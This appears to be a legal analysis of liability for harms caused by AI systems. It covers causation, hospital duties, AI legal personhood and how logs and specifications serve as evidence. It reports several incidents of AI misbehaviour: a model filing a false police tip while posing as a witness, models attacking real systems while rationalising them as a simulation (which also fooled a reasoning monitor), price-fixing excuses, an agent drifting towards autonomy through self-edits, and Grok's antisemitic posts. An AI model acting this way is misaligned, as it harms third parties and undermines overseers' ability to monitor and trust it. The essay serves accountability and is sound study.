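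Courts have also relaxed the test itself. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Scientists could not establish which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that it was enough that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk. Courts have not applied this approach outside personal injury, so it might help a patient whose scan an AI misread but not a business that lost money.

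Another exception, material contribution, applies when several careless parties contribute to one harm. *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system. Each carelessly discharges the same amount into a river, and together they push the pollution above a threshold. The exception would matter most if there were a third such plant and any two could cross the threshold. Each of the three could then truthfully say that the pollution would have crossed the threshold even without its discharge. The companies that trained, adapted and deployed a faulty AI system could make the same excuse if each had been careless.

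### Hospitals and other duties that can't be handed over

According to the Taskforce, a hospital could be vicariously liable for a doctor who used AI carelessly, but not for the AI itself, which is not a legal person.

Some organisations owe a non-delegable duty, so they remain liable even if they pay someone else to do the work. Hospitals owe one to patients, and employers owe one to staff. If an NHS trust buys a diagnostic tool and a fault in it harms a patient, the trust can't defend itself by blaming the developer. It has to compensate the patient and can then seek a contribution from the developer. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce added this analysis after its consultation, and that the trust is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

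The law is less clear if no one was negligent. As Bishop and Richards-Gaskin summarise the Supreme Court's 2013 rule, an organisation is liable when it hands an integral part of its work to a contractor who performs it negligently. If the tool's developer had also taken every reasonable precaution, the trust could argue that it was not liable because there was no negligence. Someone injured by an online shop's assistant would probably be in a weaker position still, since non-delegable duties are rare and mostly concern places such as hospitals, schools, prisons and care homes.

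### Whether the two documents conflict

The Law Commission describes a cleaning robot whose makers test it thoroughly and follow every standard. It hurts no one in testing but injures an infant in a customer's home. No one can tell whether it mistook the child for rubbish or worked out that the house would stay cleaner if the child couldn't make a mess. Although the harm was foreseeable, the family's negligence claim fails if the makers took all reasonable precautions.

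The family might still win under the Consumer Protection Act, because a robot is a physical product. But if the dangerous behaviour developed after the sale, the makers could try the later-defect defence, which the EU has now largely removed for software. The Act would not apply if the AI had no robot body.

The Law Commission also gives an example from criminal law. A company lets an AI system write to investors without anyone checking its messages, and the system learns that false statements persuade more of them to sign. Knowingly or recklessly making such statements can be a crime, but the company did not know about them and may not have seen enough risk to count as reckless. The Taskforce's statement covers only private law and unintended harm, but its account of deceit, the equivalent civil wrong, is similar. Deceit requires that the developer or user intended the false output or was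 reckless about whether it was true.

The two documents therefore agree on much of the law. Michael Workman, the lead lawyer on the Law Commission's paper, was also in the expert group that the Taskforce consulted. The Taskforce mainly predicts how courts would decide cases now, while the Law Commission is looking for areas where Parliament might need to change the law. The Law Commission adds that a gap in liability isn't necessarily a fault, since people also cause harm for which no one is liable, and the question is whether that outcome is acceptable.

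Matthew Lavy, who led the Taskforce's drafting team, told the Law Gazette that the team had deliberately avoided saying what the law should be. He acknowledged that someone might suffer harm even though it had been reasonable to use the AI, and that strict liability does not cover pure software. In that situation, in the statement's words as quoted by Freshfields, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". The victim therefore bears the loss, which the Law Commission would call a liability gap.

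They disagree more over causation. The Law Commission thinks a defendant might successfully argue that an AI's unpredicted output was an intervening cause, whereas the Taskforce's comparison with a child suggests that this argument would usually fail. Lavy also thought the difficulty of proving causation was more theoretical than real, and cited the mesothelioma cases. That seems optimistic, because the House of Lords made its exception to the usual rules on causation for workers whose employers had all broken their duties, and an injured person may be unable to show that anyone in an AI supply chain broke a duty.

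The Taskforce also has a reason to sound confident, since part of its job is to promote English law to technology companies. Lavy's comment that remedies for AI harm do "not require a new liability regime" goes beyond describing current law. It may be right for an AI that reads hospital scans, but the statement's concession about highly autonomous agents leaves the harder cases open.

### Three versions of an AI defendant

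Many of these difficulties arise because an AI system is not a legal person, and Parliament could make it one. Legal persons, such as companies, can typically own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. The Law Commission presents legal personality for AI as a possibly radical option, does not recommend it, and doubts that any current system is advanced enough to justify it.

In February 2017, the European Parliament suggested that some robots might become "electronic persons" with their own liability. The Law Commission reports that a group of experts in AI and other fields replied in an open letter that legal personality for robots would be ethically and legally inappropriate, and the proposal went no further.

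*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts from a different problem, which is that it may be unclear which AI to sue. In its example, a family's AI agent offers to speed up their internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheaper agents to survey nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the family's network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the cheaper agents no longer exist, and no one will admit to running the agent that approved the connection. The original agent and its copies could count as one defendant or eighteen.

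Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. The owner gives a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which can give other AIs limited permissions, such as signing contracts up to a certain value. Anything done with the certificate counts as the A-corp's act, and the certificate can be traced to the human owner.

Leibo and colleagues take a pragmatic view of personhood, treating it as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide up as it finds useful, so they don't propose a single kind of person. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, partly to recognise the local Māori people's duties towards it. Maritime law treats a ship as a defendant so that claimants can be paid. An AI system might similarly be subject to penalties without having a right to vote or any claim to be conscious.

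### Money to pay a judgment

Suppose a court orders the refund assistant itself, as an electronic person, to pay the burned customer £20,000. If the assistant has no money, she will get nothing. A law could require the shop to fund or insure the assistant, but then the shop would be paying after all, and making the shop strictly liable would be simpler.

An A-corp is better placed to pay because it would own money and computing power, which its AIs need for their work. But it might not own enough. If it had £500, the customer would get at most £500.

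Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could seize an agent's working capital or "arrest" its software, as it would arrest a ship. Almost any buyer would value a ship, but the refund assistant is only an instruction file and some notes running on another company's model. The idea makes more sense for an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies, because it has money to seize and there may be no one else to sue.

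### Whether the penalty would change anything

Arbel and colleagues argue that the law has to influence AI agents directly, because people will not be able to watch everything the agents do. An agent needs resources for almost any goal, so if it loses resources when it hurts people, it has a reason to be careful, whether or not it is conscious. Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation offers slight support for this. In it, Claude Opus 5 considered ignoring refund emails and noted that there was no clear penalty. A clear penalty might have changed its decision.

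However, the threat has to reach the system. A model with fixed weights learns nothing from a judgment unless someone retrains it or records the judgment in a file it reads. If the shop would do that to protect the assistant's money, it would presumably do it to protect its own, so suing the shop would work at least as well. Direct penalties seem more useful for agents that run for months with little supervision, but an agent with only £500 has little to lose by causing £20,000 of harm.

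Arbel and colleagues also expect badly run A-corps to lose their money and disappear, leaving the well-organised ones. That would take time, and people would get hurt meanwhile. Since breaking the law can be profitable, this process would also eliminate lawbreakers only if their victims could usually find and sue them.

### Developers behind the machine

The Law Commission lists separating developers from liability as a possible benefit of legal personality, because it might encourage innovation. It also lists the use of AI systems as "liability shields" as a danger. These are largely the same effect, because the protection that encourages developers leaves victims to bear the loss.

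A developer could put each of its riskiest agents into a separate electronic person with almost no money. Companies can already do something similar with subsidiaries, but English law makes them register, name their directors and the people who control them, and file accounts. The Law Commission expects that AI systems with owners would need similar rules. Compulsory insurance would do more for someone who is injured.

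An A-corp must have identifiable human owners, and Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold them responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. This is a safeguard, but it resembles negligence, so a victim whose harm occurred despite the owners' care still depends on the A-corp's money. It also doesn't settle whether a company that trained the model but owns no part of the A-corp is liable.

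Leibo and colleagues think personhood would be most useful where an agent has no owner or its owner can't be found. Using personhood in those cases would shield known developers less from liability, but if suing the agent replaced suing its owner, owners would have a reason to hide. The deployer of the agent MJ Rathbun stayed anonymous and deleted the agent's server. If the agent had been a legal person, Shambaugh could have sued it and won, but he would have had nothing to collect. Any such law should therefore keep the owner liable too, in case someone finds them.

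### A defendant that has rewritten itself

The refund assistant may have rewritten its instruction file forty times between the burn and the trial, and the shop may have moved it to a newer model, but these changes need not affect compensation. A company that has replaced all its employees still owes its old debts, and an A-corp would likewise owe the customer £20,000 no matter which AI now managed it. An electronic person would also need an entry in a register, because software can change completely inside one robot or run in a hundred robots at once.

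Deterrence is harder, because the system that loses the money may no longer have the goals or habits that led to the harm. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to become stable over time, since an AI manager would share control only with AIs that had the same goals. But Hazel_OC drifted towards more autonomy as it edited its file, and gave no sign of protecting its earlier character. A court couldn't rely on an order to restore such an agent's earlier character either, because most of the change in Tallam's experiment remained after he restored the original self-description.

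Another problem with arresting the software is that an agent, unlike a ship, can leave a copy of itself elsewhere. Freezing the agent's bank account and its contract for computing power would probably be more effective.

The A-corp's certificate also works better for contracts than for injuries. The businessman in the Davos case could have refused to rely on any promise that came without a certificate allowing payments. But an agent that breaks into a network or attacks a stranger online has no reason to attach a certificate, and without one its act does not legally count as the A-corp's. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough, so the law would have to make websites and other services turn away agents without a certificate. If services did that, a plain register linking each agent to a verified owner would give most victims someone to sue without the agent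 having to be a legal person.

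## Alignment documents and logs as evidence

With a register of owners, an injured person could find out whom to sue, but she would still need evidence of what the defendant did, knew or failed to do. Boonen could give that evidence in court. But when a system learned its behaviour or changed it later, most of the evidence has to come from the developer's published documents and the software's logs.

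### What each record can prove

The refund assistant told the customer that her faulty kettle was safe, and she burned herself. Her lawyer could start with the developer's model specification. If the developer wrote there that its model should warn people about electrical faults, it did not intend the assistant to give this advice. But the specification doesn't prove that the training worked, or that anyone checked whether it did.

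Specifications differ in how clearly they determine whether a reply was allowed. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions, so that the company's own rules override a deployer's, which override a user's. If the shop had told the model to reassure worried customers and no higher rule forbade it, the model may have worked as OpenAI intended, and attention would turn to the shop. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's specification, which it calls a constitution, contains a few absolute prohibitions but otherwise relies mostly on the model's judgement, so it is harder to tell whether a particular reply broke it.

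A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers safety tests before release, tests for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) and a detailed assessment of misalignment. Anthropic also publishes short summaries, such as the one for Claude Sonnet 5.5 that Anthropic (2026) added to its Transparency Hub in October. If the card for the kettle model showed unsafe advice in 2% of test conversations, the developer could hardly say later that it never expected any. The shop could hardly say so either, because it could have read the card before buying. A card with no such figure proves less, because the company may not have run the test. OpenAI, for example, had no release test for sycophancy when it shipped the GPT-4o update.

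A change history lists each edit to a file or program, when it was made and which account made it. An interaction log records what the customer wrote, what the assistant replied and which tools it used. Each is fairly weak evidence alone. The lawyer needs both the log and the specification to show a departure from what the developer intended, and both the log and the change history to show that an edit came before the advice.

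### Grok's instructions

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Three days later xAI apologised. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company blamed an update with "deprecated code" that it said had made Grok susceptible to extremist views in other people's posts. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that by this xAI meant the system prompt, not the underlying model, and that an outdated instruction had led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X.

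Outsiders could check part of xAI's explanation for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. In May, xAI had blamed an "unauthorized" prompt change, made early on 14 May, for Grok's claims about violence against white people in South Africa. Grok's prompts have since appeared on GitHub (The Decoder, 2025), so people could read the July instructions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes one that xAI added over the 4 July weekend, which told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The antisemitic posts came soon afterwards. This isn't clearly the instruction xAI blamed, which was about matching other people's tone. Readers of the public file could therefore confirm that xAI had changed Grok's instructions just before the posts, but not that it had blamed the right one.

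Czopek thinks Grok's training probably played a part too. Tests by the New York Times, which The Decoder summarises, fit that view. By 11 July xAI's updates had pushed Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but its answers on topics such as abortion still leaned left. So instructions can shift a model's answers a long way in a few days, but its earlier training still limits the shift.

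xAI could have separated the two causes with an experiment. It could run the July model on the same posts with the old instructions and then with the new ones. If only the new ones produced praise for Hitler, the posts would not have happened without them. Giving the new instructions to several other companies' models would then show whether Grok's training had made it unusually easy to push. An outsider could try the second test with the published prompts, but only xAI had the exact model and everything the software fed into it that week.

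The result makes little difference to xAI's responsibility, because xAI both trained the model and wrote the instructions. It would matter a great deal if a shop had written the instructions for a model it bought from someone else. The developer would then have a strong reason to blame the prompt, as xAI did, and the shop would want to see the experiment.

A week after the posts, xAI changed the prompt again to stop Grok searching for Musk's opinions when asked for its own. This change left the clearest record. Willison (2025) linked to the public entry for it and quoted the line he thought most relevant, which requires Grok's responses to come from independent analysis. Anyone could read the new wording without relying on xAI's summary, though only xAI could confirm that the public file matched the one it was running.

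### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions Claude took on real websites that the company had not intended. In some cases Claude got around a restriction on data or exploited a basic flaw in a site's software, and in others it submitted a sensitive form. Anthropic said the impact was minimal.

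In the best-documented case, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On the night of 18 July, the model submitted a made-up tip, written as if by a possible witness, through a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

Anthropic's records show what the model wrote and what instructions it had. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms. No one at Anthropic wrote the tip, so the lie was learned behaviour. But people chose to let the model act on live web pages, where forms are common. Someone who read the instructions beforehand could have predicted that the model would submit a form, though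 perhaps not that it would pose as a witness to a murder.

Anthropic told the police it had discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. It notified them nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Anthropic must have had some record of the submission throughout, since it could later quote the text, but the record was of no use until someone looked at it.

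The police could check part of Anthropic's account. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found the submission in the website's records, where it had gone to spam and never reached detectives. They could not check the instructions, which only Anthropic held. The public can check nothing about most of the other cases because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but readers must take the company's word that the impact was minimal. Rijo (2026) reports one consequence in the title of *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*.

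Readers are better placed when someone other than the developer runs the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns trials run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In nine of the 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its own report in August, more than two months before Anthropic's assessment, so readers did not have to rely on Anthropic to learn what had happened.

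### Two readings of the same logs

Even a complete log can mislead its readers. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during security exercises. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but someone had set up the exercises wrongly and it did have access. It kept writing in its reasoning that everything it saw was part of a simulation. Anthropic took this largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

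In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless about possible harm. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

Much of the new evidence came from re-running the model. Researchers replayed the log of Claude Mythos 5's attack up to a chosen point, edited what the model could see to make it clearer that the internet was real, and let it continue. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce had suggested this kind of replay as a way to prove causation, and in this case it changed the conclusion about causation.

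Which explanation is correct also affects who is responsible. An outside partner had built all the exercises. If the models attacked real companies only because of a faulty setup, much of the blame belongs to whoever was in charge of it. If a tendency from training also contributed, more of the blame belongs to Anthropic. The second explanation is worse for the company, which is a reason to believe it. Anthropic has nevertheless agreed to give METR, an outside evaluator, wide access to its transcripts and staff.

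Finding the right logs was difficult too. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a relevant group. Staff noticed the omission while collecting material for METR and found a fourth incident, from January, in that group. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The review found nothing else as serious, but automated review can also miss incidents. When Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning, it missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's talk of a simulation misled the monitor too.

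Anthropic's earlier system cards described milder versions of both problems. In a business test, for example, Claude Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices. The cards are evidence that the company could foresee some reckless behaviour, but not proof that it could foresee attacks this serious, and Anthropic says its pre-release testing gave no warning of them. An injured company would reply that Anthropic never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits, although it was already running exercises of roughly that kind.

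### The EU inquiry

The same incidents have raised the question of which activities the EU's AI Act covers. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. According to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December, the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly in December.

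Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. The exemption applies to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not to testing in real-world conditions. The companies could argue that they never meant to test in the real world and that an accidental connection doesn't turn their research into real-world testing. The Commission could answer that the exemption is meant for work that stays in the laboratory, and this work did not. The Commission's argument seems closer to the exemption's purpose, but the wording gives the companies a real chance of success.

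The logs matter here because they include dates and version numbers. The exemption may cover an early version of a model that was not yet on sale, but companies would find it harder to claim for a model already on sale. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale for months when it sent the false police tip.

### Whether breaking a specification is a manufacturing defect

A specification might help show that a model is defective, as well as what its developer intended. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, so by that definition a model that breaks its specification seems to have one.

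This would help injured people a lot, because they would not have to propose a better design or prove that anyone was careless. For example, OpenAI wrote in the February 2025 Model Spec that its assistant should not be sycophantic, and in April it released a GPT-4o update that flattered people. On this argument, someone harmed by the flattery would need only the specification, the log of her conversations and proof that the flattery caused the harm.

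The comparison has several weaknesses. One is that a single kettle can have a loose wire that the others don't, while every copy of a model is the same. This doesn't defeat the comparison, because a factory can also ruin a whole batch of kettles by using the wrong steel.

A bigger problem is that developers don't build a model directly from its specification, as a factory builds a kettle from a drawing. They choose data and reward signals that they hope will produce the behaviour they described, and no training method produces it every time. If each departure from the specification were a manufacturing defect, every language model on sale would be defective, and developers would be liable for any bad answer that caused an injury. A developer could also argue that its design was the training recipe, which it followed exactly. The flattery would then be a flaw in the recipe, and the injured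 person would again have to prove a design defect.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* supports the developers on this point. In it, Burgess (2026) starts from the principle that no one can make promises on another's behalf. If a model counts as an independent agent, as Burgess thinks advanced ones may, its developer can strictly promise only its own efforts, such as how it will train and test the model. A specification would then commit the developer only to trying to make the model behave as described. This seems too generous to a company that advertises how its product behaves and charges for it.

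A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. Suppose the specification contains a concrete, testable rule that the developer's previous model followed in 98% of test conversations and the new one follows in only 60%. The new model then falls short of the developer's previous product as well as what the developer hoped for. The earlier version of GPT-4o could in principle be used for such a comparison, but OpenAI has not published such figures.

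In most other cases, the specification is better used as evidence of a design defect, because it shows that the developer knew the behaviour was undesirable and thought a model could avoid it. For example, Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution that Claude should be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal, so after the Mythos 5 attack it could not easily claim to have been unaware of the danger.

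### Tracing a log back to people

Answering Yao's four questions about the Davos sponsorship requires a log. Yao prefers logs as evidence because it is hard to prove what a user intended by a vague instruction, and no one can yet interpret the inside of a neural network well enough for a trial. Yao's log would contain every instruction, reply, tool call and intermediate reasoning step, with times, as well as the permissions in force and any approvals. If a user switches on an autonomous mode, the log records when she gave up control and what warning she had seen.

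A log also lets a court judge each step of an incident separately, which matters because a different person may be responsible for each one. In Yao's analysis of the attack on Shambaugh, the original coding job was joint planning, while writing a personal attack was closer to drift. Publishing the attack without review raises the question of why the software allowed it.

Yao would let courts connect a user's goal to a harmful act through either the subgoals the agent declared or the tools it used. Anthropic's September assessment is a good reason to trust records of tool use more than declared subgoals. An agent's written reason for sending a payment is only its own account, while the payment record is evidence that the payment was sent.

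Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a different way of tracing the system's behaviour to a person. They worry about cases such as one in which a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. No one can sue the agents. The user gave a harmless instruction, and the developer can say it sells a general-purpose tool.

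Their solution is a legal fiction, something a court treats as true for a limited purpose. They compare it to Roman law, under which a slave was not a legal person but could run a business with a fund from his master. Creditors could claim from the master up to the value of the fund, or in full if the master had ordered the deal. With AI, a court would examine the system as if it had something like a state of mind, without making it a legal person, and use what it finds to judge the people involved.

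The court would consider how the system pursues goals in place of intent, its predictions in place of foresight, and its safeguards in place of the standard of care. Mukherjee and Chang then place the system in a causal graph, a diagram with arrows showing which people, companies and AI systems influenced one another.

For the self-editing refund assistant, arrows would run to the assistant from the shop, which set its goal and let it edit its own file, and from the developer, who left the file unlocked by default. Suppose the shop had told the assistant to cut refunds by a fifth. The court could trace the assistant's pursuit of that goal to the manager who chose the target. If the assistant's log contained a prediction that some late claims were genuine, the court could ask who received that information and who should have. It could trace the missing lock to the developer and to the shop,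 which could have changed the setting.

This is a sensible way to organise evidence, particularly when several agents pass work to each other. The second feature needs the most care. A prediction inside the assistant is evidence of what the manager could have found out by looking, not of what she knew. That makes it relevant to negligence, but it would not have established the actual knowledge that the law of mistake required in the Singapore case.

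Burgess argues more simply that responsibility runs downstream, because each part of an agent can accept or reject what it receives from the part before it. The model only recommends an action, the agent software determines whether to carry it out, and the owner chose to use the agent. Owners therefore bear most of the responsibility, though Burgess accepts that many will have agreed to the terms of use with "only half a thought". This would often be unfair to a heart patient or a small shop that can't inspect the parts upstream.

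### Vague rules and records that suit their keeper

All of these methods depend on clear and honest records, and specifications are often unclear. A court would struggle to identify a breach of a rule that a model should be helpful and avoid harm. Even the fairly specific instructions behind the Philadelphia tip leave room for argument, since one person would call a false statement to the police destructive and another would say it destroyed nothing. Example conversations are better evidence than general principles, because a judge can compare them with the disputed reply. A court can also hold vague wording against the company that chose it, as courts often do with contracts.

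The party most likely to be liable usually controls the logs. Yao would let courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design, assume that the lost material was unfavourable, or require whoever controlled the logs to disprove the claim. These rules would give companies a reason to keep good records. They would work less well against private deployers, such as the one who wiped MJ Rathbun's server, because a court must first find the deployer.

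Software can make a log harder to falsify by calculating a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each entry and the hash of the entry before it. If someone later changes entry 20, its hash no longer matches, and neither do those of entries 21 onwards. The company keeping the log could recalculate all these hashes to hide the change, so it also sends the latest one to an outsider every night. The outsider learns nothing about the contents but can later tell whether the company has altered them. This method can't reveal that an event was never recorded or that an entry was false from the start.

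### Candour and privacy

Honest records can also hurt the people who keep them. The Philadelphia police had the false tip on file but would probably never have known where it came from if Anthropic hadn't told them. A company that never searched its logs would have avoided both the criticism and any legal claim. If courts use every system card and incident report against the company that wrote it, lawyers will advise companies to write less.

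Silence protects a company less than it seems to, since courts can order it to hand over internal test results. American federal courts generally don't allow later repairs as proof of an earlier fault, so Anthropic's decision to cut web access should not count as an admission, but that rule doesn't usually protect the investigation itself. Insurance might help, and Yao suggests lower premiums for developers whose systems have good safeguards.

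Compulsory reporting would do more, because careful companies would no longer be the only ones with incidents on record. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, though one spam tip probably would not qualify. A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would not have shortened the 72 days before anyone at Anthropic noticed. To shorten that delay, the law would have to require companies to look for incidents.

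Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping everything. A companion chatbot's logs may contain a teenager's most private thoughts, and a refund assistant's logs contain names, addresses and complaints. European data protection law also limits how long a company can keep this data. One compromise is to encrypt conversation text and store it separately, delete most of it after a fixed period, and open it only for the person concerned or under a court order. The company could keep the rest of the record, including times, model versions, tool calls and permissions, for years because it reveals less about people.

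The shorter storage in this compromise would have made the January incident harder to find in August. But a history of the assistant's edits to its own instructions is tiny compared with its conversations and contains far less about customers, so privacy is a poor excuse for not keeping it.

### What a record of self-modification should contain

Specifications and system cards describe a model at the time of release. After the refund assistant has edited its instruction file forty times, the developer's figures for wrongful refusals may no longer apply, even though the weights are the same. Burgess argues more broadly that an agent's design in effect changes with every request, because the software combines models, tools and data differently each time. Burgess thinks responsibility can still be located if someone can establish in enough detail what each part promised. For an agent that edits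 itself, that means recording the changes as they happen.

The table uses invented entries for the assistant's new rule about late claims.

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 2.14 am | Whether the change came before the harm |
| Full text before and after | New line: refuse faults reported after 14 days | What the agent altered, and how to undo it |
| Trigger | Three disputed claims; no request from staff | Whether a person started the change |
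| Writer | Name and version of the model in use | Which developer to ask |
| Stated reason | Late claims are usually dishonest | The agent's own account, for what it is worth |
| Permission | Manager allowed edits on 10 January; no approval needed | Who accepted the risk |
| Notice | Email to manager, 3 March, unopened | Who could have known, and when |
| Tests afterwards | Wrongful refusals rose from 4 to 31 in 300 invented requests | Whether the danger was visible |
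| Use | Loaded in every session since 3 March | Whether the new line affected this customer |
| Fingerprint | Lodged with an outside firm at midnight | Whether anyone changed the record later |

Ordinary software, not the agent, should write these entries, and the agent should be unable to edit them. Otherwise, a change to the instruction file could also stop the logging of changes.

Other kinds of self-modification need additional records. If the system retrains itself, the old and new weights are lists of numbers that no one can read, so the record needs a copy of the old weights, the new training data and the settings. Experts could then test both versions on the same requests. If the system stores memories, the record should include which notes the software retrieved for each customer, because a note that wasn't retrieved can't have influenced the reply. If an agent copies itself, the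 record needs an entry for each copy and the version it came from.

Suppose the kettle customer was refused on 9 March. By then the shop had had six days to read a one-line email and delete a one-line rule, and the test results were available as a warning. If the developer's software had run the tests but never sent the email, the shop would have a good argument for passing the cost on.
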